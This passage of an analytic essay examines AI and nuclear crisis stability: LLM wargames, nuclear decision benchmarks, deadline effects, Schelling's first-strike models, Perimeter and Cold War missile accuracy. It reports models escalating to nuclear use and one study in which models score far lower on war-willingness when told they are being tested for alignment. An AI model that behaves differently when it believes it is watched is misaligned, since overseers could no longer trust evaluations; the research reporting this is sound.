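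One game can show that a chain of events is plausible and reveal steps that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely the chain is. Even if only 5 per cent of such games escalate, RAND's could have been one of them, so its result rules out little except lower rates. RAND also ran no matching game without AI, in which the same players might have escalated anyway. It described its report as exploratory and recommended more games.

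Researchers can learn more by giving many groups the same crisis and randomly varying one feature between groups. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that did this with experienced players. But experienced players are expensive and hard to assemble. League and Dawson also point out that players in a game are more inclined to act than real leaders.

### Language models as national leaders

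Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, and that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models. Stanford's HAI institute called the behaviour of the original five difficult to predict. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

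Kenneth Payne of King's College London thought that earlier studies were too simple to show how reputation and trust develop. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

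On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that was hidden from the models, with tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

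Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more violent. The software reported the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the resulting action. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, and in 76 per cent at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

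Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had an explicit one. The results reversed between them:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out the three games between copies of the same model.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint even while it was losing, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, the median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn. It described the strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out war.

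A tester who watched only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios. This is good advice even if the deadline did not cause the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included a regime fighting for survival and a country that feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 may have fought harder because the stakes were higher rather than because time was short. It also faced a different mix of opponents. Three of its four losses without a deadline were to Claude, but five of its eight games with a deadline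 were against Gemini.

The sample is also small. A standard test that treats the games as independent shows that, if deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a reversal as lopsided as GPT-5.2's about 6 per cent of the time. The figure for Claude is the same. The two reversals are not independent evidence, because half of each model's games in the table were against the other. Payne thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likely cause. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would be an easy way to check.

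The models may also have used nuclear weapons so often partly because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness, and a side with enough territory could win even after launching a nuclear attack.

League and Dawson found some support for this in their own game. Two AI-led nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the players set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't know which difference from Payne's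 game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

The accident rate in Payne's games raises the same issue as the interceptor's hit chance, because Payne wrote it into the rules. With a 10 per cent accident rate, a model that takes ten nuclear-level actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Halving the rate would lower that to 40 per cent. The frequency of accidental war in the games is therefore weak evidence of its frequency in reality. The models' reasoning about accidents is more informative, because Payne did not write that into the rules. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and treated this as an advantage.

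### The same question five times

A much larger test gives up the back-and-forth of a game for repetition. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave every prompt to eight models five times each, for 380,560 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

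All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43 per cent is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options for each run and used a setting that allows answers to vary. But an officer who asks such a model for advice would normally ask once, and would not know whether the answer was the usual one. By the method used earlier for field trials, even five non-nuclear answers in a row would rule out only a rate of nuclear answers above 45 per cent on that prompt.

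A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all eight models, that share was about 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

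Nobody can say which of these answers were right. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as often. Some differences between countries may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models also had to pick from a fixed list. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

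### Five seconds on a laptop

None of these studies measured how long a model took to answer. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so for three small models that a unit in the field could run on its own computer. The full benchmark tests nine models on 136 anonymised battles and other engagements since 1945. The researchers discarded scenarios that the models appeared to have memorised, which makes it less likely that the models were reciting history.

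On a gaming laptop, the small models took an average of 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, and almost none of their answers met the researchers' five-second limit. Li and colleagues then compressed the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. This cut the average to 17 to 20 seconds, but still fewer than 15 per cent of answers met the limit.

Compression also made the advice worse. Where a legal limit applied, the models' advice complied with the laws of war in 31 to 39 per cent of cases before compression and 8 to 15 per cent afterwards. The best large model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 92 per cent without compression, but Li and colleagues did not include large models in the timing test. A military that validates a large model and then fields a smaller or compressed one to save time can't assume that the results still hold.

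The test does not show how a model decides under time pressure, because the researchers let each model finish and then checked how long it had taken. A faster chip could improve the times without changing the answers. The scores also depend on three AI judges, which marked the answers against checklists written by military-law experts and were themselves among the nine models tested. This weakness matters more for the ranking of the large models than for the small models' results, where the drop is very large.

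### When the test changes the answer

The developers of all three models in Payne's games have since released newer ones. Later studies of some of these newer models don't repeat his test of deadlines, but they show that small changes in a test can still alter the results. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them for coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a fixed nuclear game and varied only the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

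The most troubling result for testers comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half the runs, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

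Adding that sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of them with it.

An interceptor flies the same way whether or not it is being tested, so engineers can apply trial results to later use. Chupilkin's result means they cannot assume the same of language models, at least when the models are told about the test. He notes that the result does not prove deception and that his sentence was unusually direct. He did not examine whether models would recognise an ordinary military exercise as a test. If they did, thousands of good answers in exercises might not show how they would advise a commander in a war.

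### What simulation does well

Simulation can be useful even if it can't predict a war. A simulated attack can include hundreds of missiles, which no test range could stage, and it puts nobody in danger. Simulation can also reveal problems that nobody had considered, since a human opponent in a wargame may well do something unforeseen. In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong cites the American strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

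Simulations are also good for comparing designs. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small battles. Such a comparison can still be valid despite some errors in the rules if they affect both designs equally, but not if they favour one, for instance by underestimating how often the enemy will jam a remote operator's radio link.

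Wargames may have their best record in training. The US Navy played many wargames with Japan as the enemy before the Second World War. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that they had anticipated nearly every aspect of the war, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. However, it is easier to recognise the right game afterwards than to pick it out beforehand. The games prepared officers for many possible wars, which is a more realistic goal than certifying that one plan or weapon will work.

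As with field trials, finding a fault in a simulation is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose an air-defence network fires twice at one missile and ignores another in a simulated attack. Even in peacetime, engineers can trace the error to a particular rule in the software and check whether the real network uses it. If it does, they have found a real fault, however crude the simulated attack was. If the error came from the simulator, they can discard the result.

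A clean result is weaker because it covers only the conditions that somebody put into the simulation. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious fault, and the simulation includes the conditions that would reveal the fault 30 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 41 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

Running the same simulation a million more times would not lower the chance of a fault further, because every run would leave out the same conditions. If the simulation covered 90 per cent of the dangerous conditions, a clean result would cut that chance to 9 per cent. These percentages are illustrative. Engineers can estimate how much their simulation covers for a short-range interceptor that has been fired live hundreds of times. For a major war, they would need a list of the things that would never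 occur to them, which Schelling pointed out no one can write.

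## Does dependence on speed make crises and arms races less stable?

A government cannot learn from simulations how its fast, untested systems would perform in a major war, but in a crisis both it and its rival must still act on some belief about them. A crisis is stable if neither side would gain by striking first. Speed weakens this stability when it makes a first strike seem likely to bring fewer losses or makes waiting seem more dangerous. It can also strengthen stability by giving leaders better warning. The effect depends largely on whether each side's weapons and commanders could survive an attack.

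### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how speed could matter. Suppose that being struck first would cost a country 100, that striking first would cost it 60 because the enemy would hit back with whatever survived, and that peace costs nothing. If p is the chance that the enemy will attack, waiting costs 100p on average. Striking first is therefore cheaper when:

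p > cost of striking first / cost of being struck first

The threshold is 60 per cent. If automation lets the country destroy more of the enemy's missiles before they launch, and so reduces its losses from striking to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent would wait with the old system and strike with the new one.

The leader acts on how the system is expected to perform, which may differ from how it would perform. If striking would still bring a loss of 60, a leader who strikes when the chance of being attacked is 40 per cent accepts that loss to avoid an average loss of 40. Misplaced confidence in an untested system can therefore lead someone to start a war that even a ruthless calculation would not justify.

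No leader knows p, and the calculation leaves out other options, such as negotiating, hiding missiles or waiting for the crisis to pass. A leader may also refuse to kill millions of people even if the calculation favors a strike. The calculation treats p as fixed, but an enemy who learns that the threshold has fallen has more reason to expect an attack, and so more reason to strike.

Schelling asked whether such fears would reinforce each other. In his basic model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each player knows the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. A rational player attacks if that chance exceeds 1 − h, so a more profitable surprise attack again lowers the threshold. But he found that fear does not build up gradually. If the risk is below the threshold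 for both players, neither chooses to attack. If it is above the threshold for one, both attack, because the other expects that player to attack.

Fear does build up gradually if the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A crew that wants to miss fewer real attacks must accept more false alarms, as in the earlier calculation about radar noise. A government that grows more afraid may therefore tell its crews to demand less evidence. This makes it more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened, which gives its rival a reason to relax its own standard of evidence. In a simplified version of the model, suppose each side answers a rise of one percentage point in the other's chance of a mistaken attack with a rise of k points in its own. An initial rise of s on one side then grows to:

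s / (1 − k²)

The initial rise grows by a third if k is 0.5 and to more than five times its size if k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the two sides never reach a stable level. Shorter time budgets worsen the problem because they leave crews with less evidence.

Schelling concluded that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since it would suffer from the enemy's false alarms. A third nuclear power complicates any such bargain. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that the idea of stability emerged from a contest between two superpowers. Two rivals might agree to make their forces less prone to react hastily, but each would still have to watch the third power.

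### Weapons that a country must use or lose

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. A government may adopt this policy if it fears that its missiles would not survive an attack. Under this policy, leaders must act before the enemy missiles land, which is why a leader has only 20 minutes in the earlier table.

Cold War strategists proposed removing the deadline by protecting the weapons. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, counts this among the most important ideas in nuclear strategy. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. In the calculation above, if the enemy's missiles could survive a first strike, striking first might bring a loss of 100, the same as being struck. The threshold would then be 100 per cent, so a leader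 would gain nothing by striking on suspicion.

In their *Introduction* to a set of essays on new technology and nuclear stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that the United States still keeps a launch-on-warning posture because its land-based missiles sit in fixed silos. They argue that if it relied on submarines and aircraft instead, it could wait to verify that warheads had landed before responding. A false alarm would then end by itself when nothing exploded. Bombers would still have to leave their bases in time, but a government can recall a bomber and cannot recall a missile. Faster missiles therefore don't always force faster decisions, because they limit the time to act only for forces they can destroy.

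AI might make hidden weapons easier to find. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and how sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines. But he doubts that an attacker could rely on this, because the attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit each one before it moved. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even a narrow stretch of sea would take a huge number of sensors.

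A hypothetical example supports his doubts. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the attempts are independent, it has an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. On average two or three would survive, each able to destroy a city. But the defender may still worry about losing the rest. Surveillance too unreliable for an attacker to trust could therefore frighten a defender into adopting launch on warning.

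Horowitz warns that fast conventional fighting could also make a government fear losing so quickly that it would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then authorise its commanders in advance to use them. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. This counterargument is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications, because an attack meant to blind one force may also blind the other.

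Governments may also have reasons to threaten a first strike even when their own weapons are well protected. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that the United States promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces. To make that promise credible, it planned to strike Soviet nuclear forces early. A country that only wanted to deter attacks on itself could have relied on well-protected missiles.

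### Perimeter

Protected missiles are useless if nobody alive can order their launch. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this situation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked once someone had switched it on. The system monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the country's leaders. It treated a broken link as a sign that the leaders were dead, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

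Perimeter was only partly automatic, because an officer still had a role in it. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active.

On one view, Perimeter relieved the pressure to launch early. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, because his forces could retaliate even if he died. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American writers Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States needs a similar "Dead Hand" system because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave less time to respond.

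On the other view, Perimeter added a new route to accidental war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that during a crisis the sensors had a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly detecting a nuclear explosion, and the link to the leaders had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. If these faults were independent, both would happen only once in a million crises. But a heavy conventional bombardment could cause both by shaking the ground, damaging a nuclear power station and cutting the link. If the link failed in half the cases in which the sensors were wrong, the chance of both faults would rise to one in 2,000. If both occurred, the officer in the bunker would be in a worse position than Petrov was in 1983, because he would believe that nuclear weapons had already exploded and that his superiors were dead, and he would have few people to ask.

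Both views can be right because they concern different errors. Perimeter made it less likely that a leader would launch after a false report of approaching missiles, but more likely that someone would launch after a false report of explosions. Nobody can say which effect was larger, because nobody knows how often Soviet leaders would have fired on a false warning without Perimeter. Nor could anyone test the whole system realistically, since that would have required a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

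### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

A government could also use an automated system to get its way in a crisis. Leaders have an obvious reason not to carry out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate, so their opponents may not believe them. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a better chance of winning. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way.

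Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a series of survey experiments, first reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Their British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people keep control of the weapons, while in the other Russia's AI will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

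| Participants | Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Believed risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference (about 39 per cent either way) | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

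The second and third studies used milder wording, which left out a sentence telling participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was automated. The studies are also hard to compare directly because each MP read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

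Even with these inconsistencies, the results give an aggressive government some reason to think that automation would help it. But in the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported defying the threat. If an automated threat fails, the machine may carry it out, whereas a person who made the same threat could back down.

In the story, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the automated system was on, which would be very hard to confirm in a real crisis. Without that confirmation, an opponent might think the announcement was a bluff. The most dangerous case would be if the system really were on, because the opponent would cross the line without expecting a response. As with the AI-played crises, participants' answers about an invented scenario are uncertain evidence of what leaders would do.

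### The race between speed and testing

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people may react too slowly to stop a fast machine once it has started to go wrong. They therefore need to be sure of its purpose before they switch it on. Checking this takes time, and a country racing a rival may think it doesn't have enough.

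The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made this argument about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They expected these weapons to spread easily and set off an arms race, since a side that kept people in control would fear being too slow. They also expected opposing systems to react to each other in ways nobody had planned, which is the problem of flash war.

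Each side may also overestimate how much the other has automated. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) examines the effects of speed and reduced human control. In his 2026 essay, Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run software that gives them different degrees of autonomy. A cautious planner will assume that the rival's drones are the more autonomous kind and will automate in response, which may lead the rival to do the same.

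Testing is tempting to cut in such a race because the loss is harder to see than a cut in the number of drones. A ministry that cancels half its tests still gets just as many drones, and gets them sooner, but the harm may appear only in a war.

Another reason is that much of the harm from an accident falls on others. Suppose, again only for illustration, that fielding a system a year early is worth 10 to a country, and that an accident with it would do 200 worth of damage. A year of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 8 to 2 per cent, preventing 12 worth of damage on average. Testing is worth the delay if the country counts all the damage. But if half the damage would fall on the enemy, neutral countries or passing airliners, testing saves the country itself only 6, less than the 10 it gains by fielding the system early. Fear of a rival raises the value of fielding early, and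 so strengthens the incentive to skip testing.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security. A country can have the better technology and still suffer from its own accidents, or from those of rivals who hurried to catch up.

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that the race will go this far. Militaries want their weapons to work, and in the United States the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to using it in critical systems. He thinks the danger is greatest if AI improves at a moderate pace, because systems may then be impressive enough to deploy but still unreliable. If progress is slower, commanders will see that AI is not ready, and if it is faster, developers may solve the safety problems before many systems enter service.

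The Pentagon has cut its operational test office and set a 30-day target for fielding new AI models. Both decisions are reasons not to rely too much on military caution, though neither concerns the launch of nuclear weapons, which the United States has promised to keep under human control.

Programmes can also cut corners without pressure from a foreign rival. According to an abstract in Texas National Security Review's *Roundtables*, Lin attributes the American military's optimism about new technology partly to its "can-do" culture and partly to competition between the armed services. He adds that managers who need funding exaggerate what their programmes will achieve.

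An arms race does not necessarily lead to war. Gavin cites Britain and France, whose naval race was the most intense of the mid-nineteenth century but did not bring them close to war. He also argues that arms control can redirect a race instead of ending it. After the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile numbers in 1972, both competed harder on quality, including accuracy, stealth and speed. His examples are good evidence that rivals can build weapons for decades without choosing to fight, but weaker evidence about a race in which each side fields software it has not finished testing, because such a race could cause a disaster that neither side chose.

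### When better information steadies a crisis

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think when a missile's flight time fixes the deadline, as an earlier calculation showed. Better information can also make them less afraid of an attack. In this section's first illustration, automation lowered the threshold for striking first to 30 per cent. The leader would still not strike first if better intelligence put the chance of attack at 5 per cent rather than 40.

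Trinkunas and Lin describe several ways in which technology might make crises more stable. Spying on a rival's computer networks may reveal that it is not preparing to attack. AI may help analysts find the few important signals in a mass of data. Secure communications let leaders tell their forces to hold back and be sure that the order arrives. Accurate long-range conventional weapons give a president a way to respond without using nuclear weapons, though they might also threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

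New technology may also help the side that is hiding. Trinkunas and Lin recall that protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 dazzled surveillance cameras with hand-held lasers, and they suggest that countries could deceive the systems that search for their missile launchers. An attacker that could not trust its own surveillance would be less likely to strike. But the same deception could make surveillance less reassuring. If a country can deceive its rival's software about where its launchers are, the rival can't rely on that software to show that the launchers are not preparing to fire.

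Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Both errors are dangerous in a warning system, since a leader might act on a false alarm or ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Experience should correct these errors, but users of a nuclear warning system only have experience of days without an attack. From that they can learn how often the system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack.

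Horowitz concludes that the result will depend mainly on how confident countries are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident country has little reason to take risks with AI. The United States, for example, chose not to develop an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, while Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Autocratic leaders may also prefer machines to officers who might disobey them. If he is right, the countries most likely to automate are those whose forces are already under the greatest pressure to fire early.

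AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this debate exaggerates the role of machines, because the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to political decisions. It cites an American law for fiscal 2025 that calls for a human in the loop, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Such rules reduce the risk that a machine will launch on its own, but they do not give the human more time or better evidence, and Russia has made no such pledge.

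### Facts and assumptions in the 2026 debate

The essays by Trinkunas and Lin, Gavin, and Horowitz appeared in a roundtable in the spring 2026 issue of the Texas National Security Review, *Strategic Stability*. Trinkunas and Lin call the contributors "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term, but the contributors worry about different things.

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott lists overconfidence among four common biases that cast doubt on the idea of a rational leader, and she notes that many new nuclear powers have rulers whom few institutions can restrain. According to the abstracts in Texas National Security Review, Schneider argues that a highly centralised command network is efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. She also argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation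 are those that exploit people's trust in their data to make them decide badly. Tracy studied how Russia's new missiles performed in Ukraine and found that observers soon came to treat supposedly revolutionary weapons as normal. He advises analysts to expect less from new weapons.

Gavin questions the premise of the rest of the debate, finding little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or military timetables have been the main causes of modern wars. Most historians now think that deliberate political choices by governments led to war in 1914, whereas Schelling's generation blamed rigid mobilisation plans. The attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it followed months of American demands that both sides knew might lead to war.

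This is a useful correction, but the record is too short to rule out an accidental nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for about 77 years without one. By the 3/p rule used earlier for field trials, that record rules out only a yearly chance above about 4 per cent, and even that assumes the danger stayed constant. The armies of 1914 also took days to mobilise, so political leaders had far more time to intervene than they would during a missile attack.

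Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether sensors can follow most of a country's submarines and mobile launchers, and whether warning software raises more or fewer false alarms than the staff it replaces. Governments keep much of the evidence secret, but a person who saw it might change their mind.

Other disagreements come from assumptions that such evidence would not change. Horowitz observes that many people who warn about AI assume governments will act unwisely, such as by automating a warning system they have good reason to distrust. McDermott's work makes that assumption more plausible, although experiments on ordinary people may not show how a president would behave. Horowitz also notes that people who credit luck for the absence of accidental nuclear war tend to see AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training see the risk as manageable.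 The two groups disagree about whether Petrov's actions in 1983 were a narrow escape or a safeguard that worked.

Two analysts might agree that new software will cut the analysis of a missile warning from 12 minutes to two, but disagree about what the government will do with the ten minutes saved. One assumes that the president will use the time to think. The other assumes that the military will come to rely on the faster process and keep more of its missiles in vulnerable silos, because it expects to be able to launch them in time. More tests of the software would not settle this disagreement.

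## When would victory in a fast automated exchange be Pyrrhic?

A country that strikes first in a crisis may lose less than if it had waited, but still lose more than the war was worth. Enemy missiles that survive the strike may destroy its cities, and smoke from its own nuclear explosions may ruin its harvests. A country may also spend so much on staying ahead of a rival that it ends up worse off even without a war. Lem's "Pyrrhic situation" combines these dangers, but they have different causes, and only some have much to do with speed.

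### Twenty survivors or sixty

Suppose a country launches a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone can fire them. It attacks 400 missile launchers, and its planners expect a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) On average, 20 launchers survive. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the typical variation in that number is:

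√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

Chance therefore typically changes the number of surviving launchers by only four or five, and the planners can be about 95 per cent sure that between 11 and 29 will survive. Each surviving launcher could destroy a city. To have an even chance of destroying all 400, the attacker would need a success rate above 99.8 per cent against each launcher.

Now suppose the targeting software contains an error that no trial revealed, so that the true success rate is 85 per cent and about 60 launchers survive. Luck alone would almost never raise the number of survivors from 20 to 60, so the planners could not have foreseen this danger from their narrow margin.

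The error does even more harm if the attacker is counting on a missile shield to stop the retaliation. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the shield stops 80 per cent of the first 25 warheads and then runs out of interceptors. Four warheads get through if 20 launchers survive, but 40 get through if 60 survive.

The planners could send more weapons at each launcher, which helps if the error makes every weapon slightly less likely to hit but leaves the misses independent. It hardly helps if the error protects particular launchers, for example because 42 of the 400 targets are decoys and the real launchers are elsewhere. Both errors produce an 85 per cent success rate when the attacker sends one weapon at each target.

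| Weapons per target | Survivors with no error | Survivors if every weapon is worse | Survivors if decoys hide 42 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 43 |
| 3 | almost none | 1 | 42 |

### Missiles that nobody had fired over the pole

American strategists argued about this kind of error during the Cold War. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system, and many in Washington came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos.

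A missile of that period steered itself only during the first minutes of flight. Its instruments measured acceleration but could not sense gravity, so engineers had to load a mathematical model of the Earth's gravity into its computer. The warheads then fell freely for most of the half-hour journey. Random errors scattered them around an average point of impact. An error in the gravity model, or an unexpected wind over the target area, could cause what engineers called "bias", a shift of that average point away from the target for many warheads at once.

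Critics pointed out that nobody had measured the bias on wartime routes. American crews fired their test missiles west from California to a Pacific lagoon, and Soviet crews fired theirs east across Siberia. In a war, both would fire north. Engineers could adjust the guidance until the test shots landed on target, but the physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential adviser, said the bias changed whenever they tried a new missile or a slightly different range. Alexander and Andrew Cockburn quoted him in *The Myth of Missile Accuracy* (The New York Review of Books, November 1980), and the journalist James Fallows made a similar case in *National Defense* (1981).

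Defenders trusted the physics and the test data. Satellites had mapped the Earth's gravity fairly precisely, and each test flight produced months of data for engineers to analyse. An Air Force colonel told the Cockburns that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, complained that the Cockburns had distorted his views and made too much of accuracy. He thought Soviet planners would have to make a series of very difficult assumptions before risking a first strike, and that accuracy was a small part of one of them.

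In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) calculated the effects of such errors, which made the dispute easier to judge. They considered a Soviet attack that aimed two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos. A warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of a silo to destroy it.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Silos destroyed with no bias | Silos destroyed with a bias of about 280 metres |
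|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| Three missiles in four work | 72% | 50% |
| Dust and wind from the first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength all turn out badly for the attacker | 45% | 31% |

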